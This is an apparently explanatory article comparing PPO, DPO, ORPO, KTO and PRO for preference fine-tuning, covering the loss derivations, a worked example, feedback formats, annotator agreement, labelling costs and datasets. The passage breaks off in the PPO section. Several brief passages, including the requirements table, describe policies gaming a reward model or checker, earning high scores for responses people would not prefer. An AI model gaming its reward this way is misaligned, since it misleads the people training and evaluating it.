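# PPO, ORPO, KTO and Preference Ranking Optimisation: Choosing a Method for Aligning Generative Models

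## What preference fine-tuning does to a model

Preference fine-tuning uses judgements of a generative model's outputs to change how likely the model is to produce them. The model is usually a language model. People, or another model standing in for them, judge that one response is better than another or that a response is bad. Before this stage, a developer pretrains the model on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), and then uses supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train it to reproduce existing good responses.

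*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows what the later training stages change by comparing how two models respond to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, gives George W. Bush's name, then loosely connected web text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an Allen Institute for AI model that has been through the later stages, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

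Preference fine-tuning made up most of the work after pretraining in early 2023, but it is now one of several stages. The November 2026 version of Lambert's textbook divides this work into SFT, preference fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which is used where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics. *WildTrace* (2026), a paper on detecting training data, describes much the same sequence, with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) as the middle stage.

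Lambert describes the middle stage as largely a matter of style and of preferences that are hard to write down, with a smaller gain in ability. Early evidence suggests that its effect can be large. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used the classic three-step form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on demonstrations, trained a reward model on contractors' rankings of its outputs, and then optimised the language model against that reward. Contractors preferred the result, InstructGPT, to a model with SFT alone about 73% of the time. InstructGPT also made up information about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks where the answer had to come from the supplied text (21% against 41%), though that difference reflects SFT as well as the preference stage. Scores on some public tests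 of reading comprehension and translation fell, but mixing pretraining updates back in recovered most of the loss.

### What imitation leaves out

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, given the prompt and the text so far. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these steps:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_t \pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

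The symbol $\pi$ stands for the policy, a reinforcement learning term that here means the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses. Nearly every formula in this field uses logarithms, because they turn awkward products of many small numbers into sums. A log-probability is zero or negative, and closer to zero means more likely.

SFT takes a response that somebody considers good and raises its log-probability. The loss, the number that training tries to make small, is

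$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}=-\sum_t \log \pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

The supervised fine-tuning loss includes only the tokens of the good response. Because the probabilities at each step sum to one, raising the probability of the right token lowers the others, but the loss doesn't distinguish rude or false alternatives from those that are merely different.

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, examined the consequences by fine-tuning OPT-350M, a small language model, on the preferred responses in HH-RLHF, a set of dialogues from Anthropic in which people had chosen between two replies. They did not train on the rejected replies but tracked their log-probability, which rose along with that of the preferred replies. Some rejected replies ended up more probable than their preferred counterparts. Both replies in a pair are fluent dialogue on the same subject, so a model that gets better at dialogue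 assigns both a higher probability. One small model on one dataset is weak evidence for the size of the effect, but the gap in the loss function exists at any scale. Consistent with this, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found that further fine-tuning a six-billion-parameter SFT model on preferred summaries brought no significant improvement.

An obvious fix is to make good responses more likely and bad ones less likely, but training also needs some measure of how much better one response is than another, and some limit on how far the model may move. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version of this fix could cause the model to degenerate.

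### Reward, and a price for moving away

The standard objective supplies both. Suppose a function $r(x,y)$ gives each response a numerical reward. Then the aim is to find the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The left-hand term is the average reward of the policy's responses to prompts from a dataset $D$. The right-hand term is the KL penalty. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model that training starts from, normally the model after SFT. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the log-ratio $\log[\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)]$. It is zero when the two models have the same output distribution and grows as their distributions diverge. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty,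 so a smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the reference model to increase its reward.

Rafailov and colleagues argue that a reward model is reliable only on the kind of text it was trained on, so a policy that drifts too far from its starting model can produce text that scores well for bad reasons. Penalising that drift reduces this risk and also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a handful of high-scoring responses. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) add in *KTO* that maximising reward alone may come at the expense of grammatical text.

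The policy generates text by sampling discrete tokens, and gradients cannot pass through the sampling step. Ordinary gradient descent therefore cannot maximise the objective directly, a limitation that shaped later methods. The usual solution was to subtract the penalty from each response's reward and maximise the result with a reinforcement learning algorithm.

### From comparisons to the DPO loss

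The objective also needs a reward, and people do not carry one around in numerical form. They find it easier to say which of two responses they prefer. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects the two:

$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The chance that a person prefers $y_1$ depends only on the difference in reward. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. The formula allows for noise, which is useful because the contractors who labelled data for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. It also makes the strong assumption that every response has a single score, so it cannot represent a population whose majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, or two groups of people with opposite tastes.

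A reward model is a network that developers fit to comparisons by means of this formula. Rafailov and colleagues showed that one can skip it. Their derivation starts by rewriting the objective. For a single prompt, maximising reward minus penalty is the same as minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right]
=\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big)-\log Z(x)$$

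where

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

and $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions match, the best policy is $\pi^*$ itself. In words: take the reference model and multiply the probability of each response by the exponential of its reward over $\beta$.

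This closed form had been in the literature for years. It is no use for generating text, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{47}$ responses of ten tokens alone. But one can turn the equation round and solve it for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the intractable term cancels. What remains is a probability of preference in terms of two models that anyone can evaluate. Putting the trainable policy $\pi$ in place of $\pi^*$ and taking the negative log-likelihood of the human choices gives the DPO loss, where $y_w$ is the chosen response, $y_l$ the rejected one and $h$ the log-ratio:

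$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w)-h(y_l)\,]\big),\qquad h(y)=\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Training averages this loss over the dataset. $\beta$ times the log-ratio acts as an implied reward, which is why the paper's subtitle calls the language model "secretly a reward model". Like the naive method, each gradient step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, but it weights each pair by the probability that the implied rewards assign to the wrong ordering. Pairs whose implied rewards already strongly favour the chosen response therefore have little further effect.

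Together, the two formulas show how strongly the optimal policy depends on $\beta$. A reward difference of 1 means a fairly mild preference of 73%. At $\beta=0.1$, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, the optimal policy multiplies the odds between the two responses by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. At $\beta=0.5$, which they used for summarisation, the factor is $e^{2}$, or about 7.

### A worked example

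The following invented example also applies to the other methods. One prompt has three responses, each 10 tokens long, which people rank A, B and C, from best to worst. Each log-probability is the total for the whole response.

| Response | Human rank | Policy | Reference model | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −8 | −9 | +1 |
| B | 2 | −6 | −6 | 0 |
| C | 3 | −12 | −11 | −1 |

Training has moved the policy a little in the right direction. A has become more probable than it was under the reference model, B has stayed put and C has become less probable. For the pair in which A is the chosen response and B the rejected one, at $\beta=0.1$,

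$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(0.1\times(1-0)\big)=-\log 0.525\approx 0.644$$

Before training, the policy and reference model were identical, so the loss was $\log 2\approx 0.693$. Training has made only a little progress since then, as the probability of preferring A implied by the rewards is now 52.5%. If the gap between the log-ratios were 10 instead of 1, that probability would be 73%.

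The policy is still about seven times as likely to write B as A ($e^{-6}$ against $e^{-8}$), but the DPO loss has improved because B was about twenty times as likely under the reference model. The loss measures change from the reference model, regardless of which response is now more likely. A method without a reference model can use only the raw probabilities, and B's is higher. The DPO loss also depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. If A's log-ratio had fallen to −4 and B's to −5, the loss would still be 0.644, even though both responses would be less likely than at the start.

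### Fresh samples and fixed datasets

The original objective averages over responses sampled from the policy, while the DPO loss averages over responses in a fixed dataset. Data are on-policy when the current policy generates them during training, and offline when they were collected beforehand. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) contrasts DPO, which learns from a static set of preferences, with GRPO, a relative of PPO that keeps sampling from the policy as it changes. It calls DPO "off-policy", a term that many papers use for the same contrast. *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) groups KTO with DPO, since KTO also trains on a fixed dataset.

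Offline training is simpler because it doesn't require generating text during training, but its coverage is limited. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that DPO and its simpler relatives inherit the limits of their preference data and do no exploration. *LLM Post-Training* (Kumar, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) raises a related concern that, after training by token-by-token imitation, early mistakes can cascade when the model continues its own text, because nothing in training corrected them.

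*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) gives a small example of how DPO can fail when preference data has poor coverage. There are three possible responses, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The dataset contains one comparison, in which the first response beats the second. The DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever the second response has probability zero, regardless of the third response's probability. A policy that gives the first response 0.1 and the third 0.9 therefore minimises the loss, even though nobody judged the third response and the reference model never writes it. The KL-regularised objective would rule this policy out. The example is stylised, since a real language model gives every response a non-zero probability, and the DPO derivation assumes this. The problem still applies to real models, because DPO and the original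 objective agree on the best policy when comparisons cover the space of responses, but real datasets cover only a small part of it.

The line between online and offline methods is also not a firm one, because whether the data are fresh depends partly on how developers set up the pipeline. Some developers sample new responses from a partly trained model, have people judge them and run DPO again. Conversely, Ethayarajh and colleagues ran a version of PPO's loss on a fixed dataset, with a dummy reward of +1 for every preferred response and −1 for every rejected one. It did as well as DPO on every model they tried except the largest, Llama-30B.

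### One optimiser and three losses

PPO, ORPO, KTO and PRO are different kinds of method, although they often appear together in lists of alignment methods as if they were interchangeable. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) is an optimiser that takes a policy and a source of reward and raises the expected reward in steps of limited size. The user chooses the source of reward. It may be a reward model trained on human comparisons or, as Xu and colleagues point out, a ground-truth reward where one exists, which removes the need to train a reward model.

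ORPO, KTO and PRO are loss functions. Each takes labelled text and the probabilities the model gives to that text, and returns a number for ordinary gradient descent to reduce. Comparing PPO with KTO therefore means comparing two pipelines, and PPO's results depend partly on the quality of its reward model. The losses also differ in how closely they follow the shared objective. KTO keeps the reference model and the log-ratio, while ORPO and PRO drop the reference model and rely on an SFT term to keep the policy close to good text.

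The order in which the methods appeared explains much of their design. PPO, the oldest, was not developed for language. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. It was meant to stop repeated updates on one batch of experience from changing a policy so much that it performed badly. The existing safeguard, trust region policy optimization, was complicated and did not work with some common network designs. On seven robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the version with no limit on updates averaged −0.39, largely because it did far worse than chance on one task. PPO, which puts a simple limit on each update, averaged 0.82. Five years later, InstructGPT made it the standard optimiser for human feedback.

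DPO appeared in May 2023 as a way to avoid the cost and instability of that pipeline. By Lambert's account, no clearly influential model used it until the autumn, when work on Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 showed that it needed a lower learning rate.

PRO (Preference Ranking Optimization) followed DPO by a month. In *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2023) also criticised RLHF as complex and sensitive to its settings, and they objected that existing methods split rankings into pairs. For InstructGPT, for example, contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time, and the reward model learned from the 6 to 36 pairs that each ranking yields. PRO instead trains the policy on the whole ranking.

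The two methods from 2024 each remove something that DPO requires. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) removes the need for paired responses. Ethayarajh and colleagues observed that preferences are scarce and expensive to collect, whereas judgments of a single response as good or bad are cheaper and far more plentiful, so they built a loss that needs only those judgments. ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization), from March of that year, still uses pairs but removes the separate SFT stage and the frozen reference model. Hong and colleagues had seen SFT raise the probability of rejected responses along with chosen ones, so they added a small penalty on the rejected response to the SFT loss. A single training run then handles both SFT and preference alignment.

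## Matching the method to the feedback available

The choice of method depends first on which judgements a team already has and which it can afford to collect. A company whose product has a thumbs-up button will have many ratings of individual responses. A team that hires annotators can ask them for comparisons or rankings, and a team working on mathematics may need no human judgements. DPO, the baseline, assumes only that the chosen response in each pair is better than the rejected one.

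### What each method takes

PPO needs a source of reward and a supply of prompts. The prompts need no labels, because the policy writes its own responses to them during training. The reward usually comes from a reward model trained on comparisons between responses. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings on 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and used another 31,000 unlabelled prompts for PPO. Training this way relies on the reward model staying accurate on responses no annotator has seen.

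When a program can check the answer, the prompts and the checker are enough for training. However, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) note in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a paper on training reward models, that simple rules often fail to capture more complicated preferences.

ORPO uses the same pairs as DPO, but its SFT term trains the model to reproduce the chosen response, so that response has to be good enough to imitate, not just better than the rejected one. Hong and colleagues removed pairs in which the two responses were identical or one was empty. They also trained Mistral 7B on two similarly sized versions of the UltraFeedback dataset, one of them cleaned. The cleaned version raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 1.0, an automated test of instruction following, from 87.9% to 91.4%. On the harder AlpacaEval 2.0, the gain was under one point, which is within the margin of error.

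KTO takes a prompt, one response and a label of desirable or undesirable. Whoever assigns the label has to judge the response on its own, since there is no second response to compare it with. Clicks on a thumbs-up button fit this format, although training on users' approval carries risks.

PRO takes a prompt with two or more responses ranked by quality. Its loss treats every position in the ranking as correct, and an SFT term trains the model to imitate the top response, as in ORPO. Long human rankings are rare. Song and colleagues made theirs by adding responses from other language models to existing pairs. Manual sorting was slow and costly, so they used a reward model to sort the results, which means the longer rankings in their experiments reflect that model's judgement more than people's.

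### Converting one format into another

Few datasets come in the format a method needs. The three responses from the worked example, which people ranked in the order A, B, C, show what information is kept when the data is converted.

A ranking of $K$ responses gives $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so ranking A, B and C in that order gives A over B, A over C and B over C. The pairs preserve the full order, but each response appears in $K-1$ of them. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled such pairs into one dataset, their reward model overfitted in a single pass. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same training step solved the problem and saved computation. The same repetition could cause overfitting when long rankings are split into pairs for DPO or ORPO.

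PRO also accepts pairs, since a pair is a ranking of length two. Building a longer ranking from pairs requires enough comparisons to determine the whole order, and those comparisons must not form a cycle.

The usual conversion from pairs to binary feedback labels the chosen response desirable and the rejected one undesirable. Ethayarajh and colleagues did this for most of their KTO experiments and called it "a naive assumption". In the example, A gets two good labels, B gets one good and one bad, and C gets two bad. With KTO's default weights, B's two labels cancel if they fall in the same batch. More generally, the response at rank $k$ of $K$ gets $K-k$ good labels and $k-1$ bad ones, so higher-ranked responses still get a larger share of good labels. But the conversion also adds a judgement of absolute quality that the ranking doesn't contain, so A gets two good labels even if all three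 responses are poor.

Scores are a sounder basis for binary feedback, because the annotator judged each response separately. Suppose someone gives A, B and C scores of 5, 4 and 1. A threshold of 3 makes A and B desirable and C undesirable, so the labels no longer show that A scored higher than B. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest giving more weight to extreme scores, which would preserve some of this information.

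Turning scores into a ranking keeps the order of the responses but discards the size of the gaps between them. In *LiPO*, a study of ranking losses, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024) compare a list scored 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 with one scored 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. A loss that uses only ranks treats the two lists identically, and it also has to impose an order on tied responses. Song and colleagues propose a variant of PRO that uses a reward model's scores to penalise a much worse response more heavily than a slightly worse one.

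Binary labels yield preference pairs only when a prompt has both a good and a bad response. If A and B are good and C is bad, the labels rank A and B above C but don't rank A against B. A prompt with $g$ good and $b$ bad responses gives $g\times b$ pairs, so nine responses yield at most 20 of the 36 pairs that a full ranking would give. Logs from a live product usually hold one response per prompt and so yield no pairs, which makes KTO the only one of the three losses that can use them.

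All these conversions assume that people would have given consistent judgments in the other format. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites evidence that preferences inferred from ratings differed significantly from those inferred from rankings, for both human and AI annotators.

### How far annotators agree

Agreement rates are hard to compare across studies because they depend on how many options the annotator has. When the choice is between two responses, random guessing gives 50% agreement.

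The most detailed figures for comparisons come from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which trained models on people's choices between summaries. Agreement averaged about 73%. It ranged from about 65% for the weakest labellers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the best labellers on the easiest. The hardest comparisons were between two samples from the same policy, which is what a team gets when it collects fresh on-policy data. Researchers who discussed the cases reached about 95%, which suggests that much of the disagreement came from missed details rather than taste. Taking the majority of three labels tripled the labelling but raised agreement with the researchers only from 72% to 77%.

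Annotators agree less often when they have more options. *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for instruction following, let annotators declare a tie and found 67% agreement on average, ranging from 60% to 74% across eleven kinds of task. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), where people chose among four responses, the paper's authors agreed with one another about 60% of the time. They agreed with hired labellers 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another, where guessing would give 25%.

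Kappa statistics measure agreement on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref, a set of 10,000 human-labelled pairs, and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, which has 12,000. These values are low for datasets that developers use as ground truth.

The case for KTO would be stronger if single verdicts were more reliable than comparisons, but the evidence is mixed. In *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), two annotators agreed on whether a response was acceptable in 84% of 119 examples, and had an agreement score of 72% on which of two responses was better. However, the 84% is not corrected for chance. If each annotator accepts 80% of responses, they will agree 68% of the time by chance. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) made a fairer comparison, using images. Five annotators judged the same 612 pairs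 both directly and through separate five-point ratings, which the researchers then converted into preferences. Kappa was 0.373 for the direct preferences and 0.306 for the converted ratings. Because the study used five-point ratings of images rather than binary labels of text, it does not settle the matter for KTO, but it is evidence against assuming that single judgements are more reliable.

Researchers have studied full rankings less. In *Is ChatGPT a Better Explainer than My Professor?* (2024), three annotators each ranked three explanations on 104 tasks. Two of them had a moderate rank correlation of 0.42, but the agreement score for all three was only 0.167.

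### What disagreement and ties do to each format

Reward modelling works fairly well when annotators genuinely disagree, because under the Bradley–Terry model a larger majority for one response implies a larger difference in reward. This requires enough similar comparisons in the data for the errors to average out.

A wrong label does more damage under ORPO than under DPO. Swapping the two responses in a pair reverses the preference term in both methods, but in ORPO it also makes the worse response the target of the SFT term. The damage depends on how bad that response is, and there is little if both responses are decent.

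Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that noise harms KTO less, because examples on which the policy strongly contradicts the label have little influence on training. For the same reason, KTO can ignore correct labels that are hard to learn. They recommend DPO for preference data with little noise and few contradictions, and KTO for the rest, partly because of a theorem about contradictory preferences.

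A ranking is more likely than a single comparison to contain an error. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to whole rankings, and PRO's loss has nearly the same form. If each response has a reward 1 higher than the next, an annotator who follows Plackett–Luce orders any two neighbours correctly 73% of the time, but ranks three responses correctly only 49% of the time and nine only 3% of the time. The ranking of nine is still useful because, on average, about 33 of its 36 pairs are in the right order. A ranking loss can also average out errors over many prompts, but on any one prompt it pushes the policy towards an order that probably contains an error.

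When two responses are equally bad, labelling the pair more carefully does not help, because a forced choice between them is arbitrary. The reward model correctly learns that the two are about equal, but the comparison does not show that both are bad. ORPO and PRO train the policy to imitate whichever response won. KTO handles this case correctly if an annotator labelled both responses undesirable, but not if the labels came from splitting a pair, because one of the bad responses then counts as good. When two responses are equally good, the errors are reversed, and a pairwise method penalises a response that deserved no penalty.

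Discarding the doubtful cases can remove useful comparisons. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues that agreement depends heavily on the gap in quality between the two responses, so selecting for high agreement leaves mostly obvious comparisons, from which a model can learn little. The survey of human feedback also cites a finding that dropping low-confidence examples generally did not help reward models. Removing exact ties and pairs of bad responses is safer, particularly for ORPO and PRO.

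### Time and price per label

A human comparison costs well under a dollar in most estimates. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated $0.67, using a cloud provider's list price for 304 words of reading. In 2025, Liu, Zeng and colleagues reported that each pair took 10 seconds to 5 minutes and cost $0.10 to $0.70. Longer answers and fact-checking push the cost towards the top of that range.

Ratings and rankings are harder to price separately. Annotators in the explanation study each earned $135 for 104 tasks, which took them 7 to 10 hours, or about $1.30 and four to six minutes per task. Each task included 24 ratings and a ranking of three responses, so a ranking alone should cost much less. Ranking also lets an annotator read a long prompt once for several responses. A binary label can cost almost nothing when users supply it by clicking a button, but a paid annotator still has to read the prompt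 and the response.

AI judges are far cheaper than human annotators. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* estimated that GPT-4 cost $0.06 per comparison at 2023 prices, excluding setup costs, even though it judged each pair twice, once in each order, to reduce position bias. The gap widens with longer lists of responses. In *HRLAIF* (2024), an AI judge based on GPT-3.5 labelled nine responses to a prompt for ¥0.32. Human labelling, with three annotators per pair, cost ¥6.3 for each of the 36 pairs. The paper gives the human total as about ¥150 per prompt, although multiplying its own figures gives ¥227. Both totals are hundreds of times the cost of the AI judge.

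By 2025 this had changed how developers build large datasets. Liu, Zeng and colleagues started with 40 million preference pairs from public sources. People checked a small part, and language models labelled further pairs after seeing similar examples with human labels. Reward models then filtered the rest without human involvement. The team kept 26 million pairs for training. Human labels for all of them, at $0.10 to $0.70 each, would have cost between $2.6 million and $18 million. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs brought almost no gain. The human annotators could consult search engines and AI assistants, as long as they made the final judgement themselves.

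The price of an AI label depends on token prices rather than wages, which set the price of a human label. At a tenth of GPT-4's 2023 token price, the $0.06 comparison would cost about half a cent. A team starting in 2026 will therefore probably spend the most on checking that the judge is right, which still requires asking people when the question is one of taste. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, for example, took its ground truth on aesthetics from experts.

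How often an AI judge agrees with human annotators depends on who the annotators are. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), GPT-4 judged 209 pairs, with ties as a third option, and agreed with trained in-house annotators 64% of the time but with annotators hired from the general public only 44% of the time. Accuracy also varies by task. *HRLAIF* found its basic AI labels much less accurate on problem-solving than on open questions. Mistakes by many human annotators partly cancel out, but a single AI judge that favours long answers will favour them throughout the dataset, and collecting more of its labels won't remove that bias.

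### The datasets in later experiments

Three public datasets recur in comparisons of these methods, and each one suits some methods better than others.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which has about 162,000 comparisons, 118,000 for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. Workers from two online platforms chatted with language models, mostly of 52 billion parameters, and chose between two replies at each turn. The team dropped ties and the weakest preferences. Workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers about 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues call poor. Workers did little fact-checking and often preferred replies with web links that didn't work.

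In the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, the chosen reply may still be harmful. Workers tried to provoke harmful replies and then picked the more harmful of two. Training reverses this choice, so the less harmful reply becomes the chosen one. A harmful chosen reply is acceptable for DPO or a reward model, but ORPO, or KTO with split pairs, can train the policy towards it.

The UltraFeedback dataset can supply pairs, rankings or binary labels because it contains scores. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built it from 63,967 prompts in six public datasets, collecting four responses to each from a pool of 17 models. GPT-4 scored the four responses together, rating each from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The scores give 340,025 of the roughly 384,000 possible pairs, and ties probably account for the rest. Hong and colleagues used a version with one pair per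 prompt.

To check the AI judgements, Cui and colleagues had three students compare 400 pairs drawn from UltraFeedback and three test sets. GPT-4 agreed with each student about 60% of the time, about as often as the students agreed with one another (55% to 58%). Guessing would give 33% agreement. A method that does well on UltraFeedback has still learned GPT-4's preferences, and many experiments then use GPT-4 to judge the result.

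*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) presents a dataset of 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings, gathered from more than 13,500 volunteers. The messages form branching conversations, in which several replies can follow the same prompt, and volunteers ranked those replies. To merge conflicting rankings, the project used a variant of Tideman's method, a voting rule that accepts majority preferences from strongest to weakest and skips any that would create a cycle. Most messages are in English or Spanish, and a small number of volunteers wrote much of the text.

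OpenAssistant is the only one of the three with human rankings of more than two replies, but filtering shrinks it quickly. Liu, Qin and colleagues kept only English prompts with exactly three ranked replies, which left 2,600 for training. On the 155 prompts they held out, a model trained with a PRO-type ranking loss won 23.5% of comparisons with the top-ranked human reply, and a model trained with a loss that used all the pairs won 25.5%. The difference is about three prompts, which is too small to show an advantage for either loss.

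### Requirements by method

The table lists the least that each method can run on, with DPO for comparison.

| Method | Minimum data | What the data must satisfy | What happens if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Preference pairs | The chosen response is better than the rejected one | The policy learns the wrong preference, or noise where the two are equal |
| PPO with a reward model | Comparisons, plus unlabelled prompts | The comparisons cover the kind of responses the policy will write | The policy earns high scores for responses people would not prefer |
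| PPO with a checker | Prompts and a program that checks answers | The check captures what matters about the answer | The policy passes the check and neglects everything else |
| ORPO | Preference pairs | The chosen response is also good enough to imitate | The policy learns to reproduce poor responses |
| KTO | Single responses with a good or bad label | The label holds in absolute terms, with both kinds present | Split pairs teach the policy that the better of two bad responses is good |
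| PRO | Rankings of two or more responses | The whole order is right, with real gaps between ranks and a top response worth imitating | The policy learns distinctions that do not exist, or imitates the best of a bad list |

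## Running PPO

A PPO run for preference fine-tuning starts with two ordinary training jobs, SFT and reward modelling. Then, in a loop, the policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the optimiser updates the policy by a limited amount. The loop uses four networks: the policy, the frozen reference model, the reward model and a critic, which predicts the reward still to come. InstructGPT set this template in 2022, and later pipelines mostly change its settings or remove one of its parts.

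### SFT and the reward model

SFT supplies both the starting policy and the reference model. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for InstructGPT, whose SFT dataset had about 13,000 prompts. Ouyang and colleagues trained their baseline SFT models for 16 passes through the data. Judging by the loss on held-out demonstrations, the models overfitted after the first pass, but further passes still improved reward-model scores and human ratings, so they picked the final version by its reward-model score. The models that PPO started from were trained for only two passes, with 10% pretraining text mixed in.

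A reward model is a language model with a different last layer. The usual layer gives a score to every token in the vocabulary, and the replacement gives one number for the whole prompt and response. Training fits that number to human comparisons through the Bradley–Terry model. For a prompt $x$ with $K$ ranked responses, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}=-\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\sum_{(w,l)}\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

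Here $r_\phi$ is the reward model with weights $\phi$. The sum runs over all pairs in the ranking, and $y_w$ is the higher-ranked response in each pair. Dividing by the number of pairs, $\binom{K}{2}$, gives every prompt the same weight, however many responses the contractors ranked.

Suppose the reward model scores A, B and C from the worked example at 2.0, 1.0 and 0. The pairs A and B, and B and C, each contribute a loss of 0.313, and the pair A and C contributes 0.127, so the average is 0.251. The loss depends only on differences in score, so Ouyang and colleagues fixed the zero point by shifting the scores to give the contractors' demonstrations an average of 0.

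They used one reward model of six billion parameters for policies of every size, up to 175 billion. A larger reward model could reach a lower loss, but its training was less stable and it greatly increased the compute PPO needed. The number of passes over the training data mattered most, because the reward model quickly overfitted after more than one. Changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference. When tested with one group of contractors held out at a time, the reward models predicted the choices of the groups they had trained on 72.4% of the time and those of the held-out group 69.6% of the time. Both figures are close to the rate at which contractors agreed with each other, so there was little room to predict individual labels better.

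When an automatic checker replaces the reward model, the score can be very simple. In their coding experiments, Xu and colleagues gave a program a reward of 10 if it passed all its tests and 0 otherwise.

### From one score to a reward for every token

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a series of actions. In text generation, each action is the next token $y_t$, and the state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens written so far. The reward model gives a score only once the response is complete, while the KL penalty applies at every token. For a response of $T$ tokens, the reward at token $t$ is

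$$r_t=-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}+\mathbb{1}[t=T]\;r_\phi(x,y)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[t=T]$ equals 1 at the last token and 0 everywhere else. Because log-probabilities add up over tokens, the total for the response is its score minus $\beta$ times its log-ratio.

Suppose the policy has written response A, which scores 2.0 and has a log-ratio of +1. At $\beta=0.1$ the penalty is 0.1, and the penalised reward is 1.9. If the ten tokens contribute equally to the log-ratio, each one is penalised by 0.01. The first nine then have a reward of −0.01 each, and the last has 1.99.

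Response C has a log-ratio of −1, so its penalty is negative and its reward rises by 0.1. This is correct because the KL divergence is an average over the policy's own responses, and single terms can be negative even though the true average cannot.

### Estimating the advantage

PPO trains on the advantage, which is how much better the outcome was after a token than the policy's average outcome from the same point. It uses this comparison because a reward of 1.9 is good on a prompt where the policy usually gets 0.5 but poor on one where it usually gets 3.

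The critic supplies that average. Its output $V(s_t)$ predicts the total reward from token $t$ to the end. Like the reward model, it is usually another copy of the language model with a single-number output. As *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains, the reward model stays fixed and scores a finished response, while the critic gives an estimate at every token and has to keep learning, because the expected reward changes as the policy does.

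The standard way to turn these predictions into advantages comes from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*:

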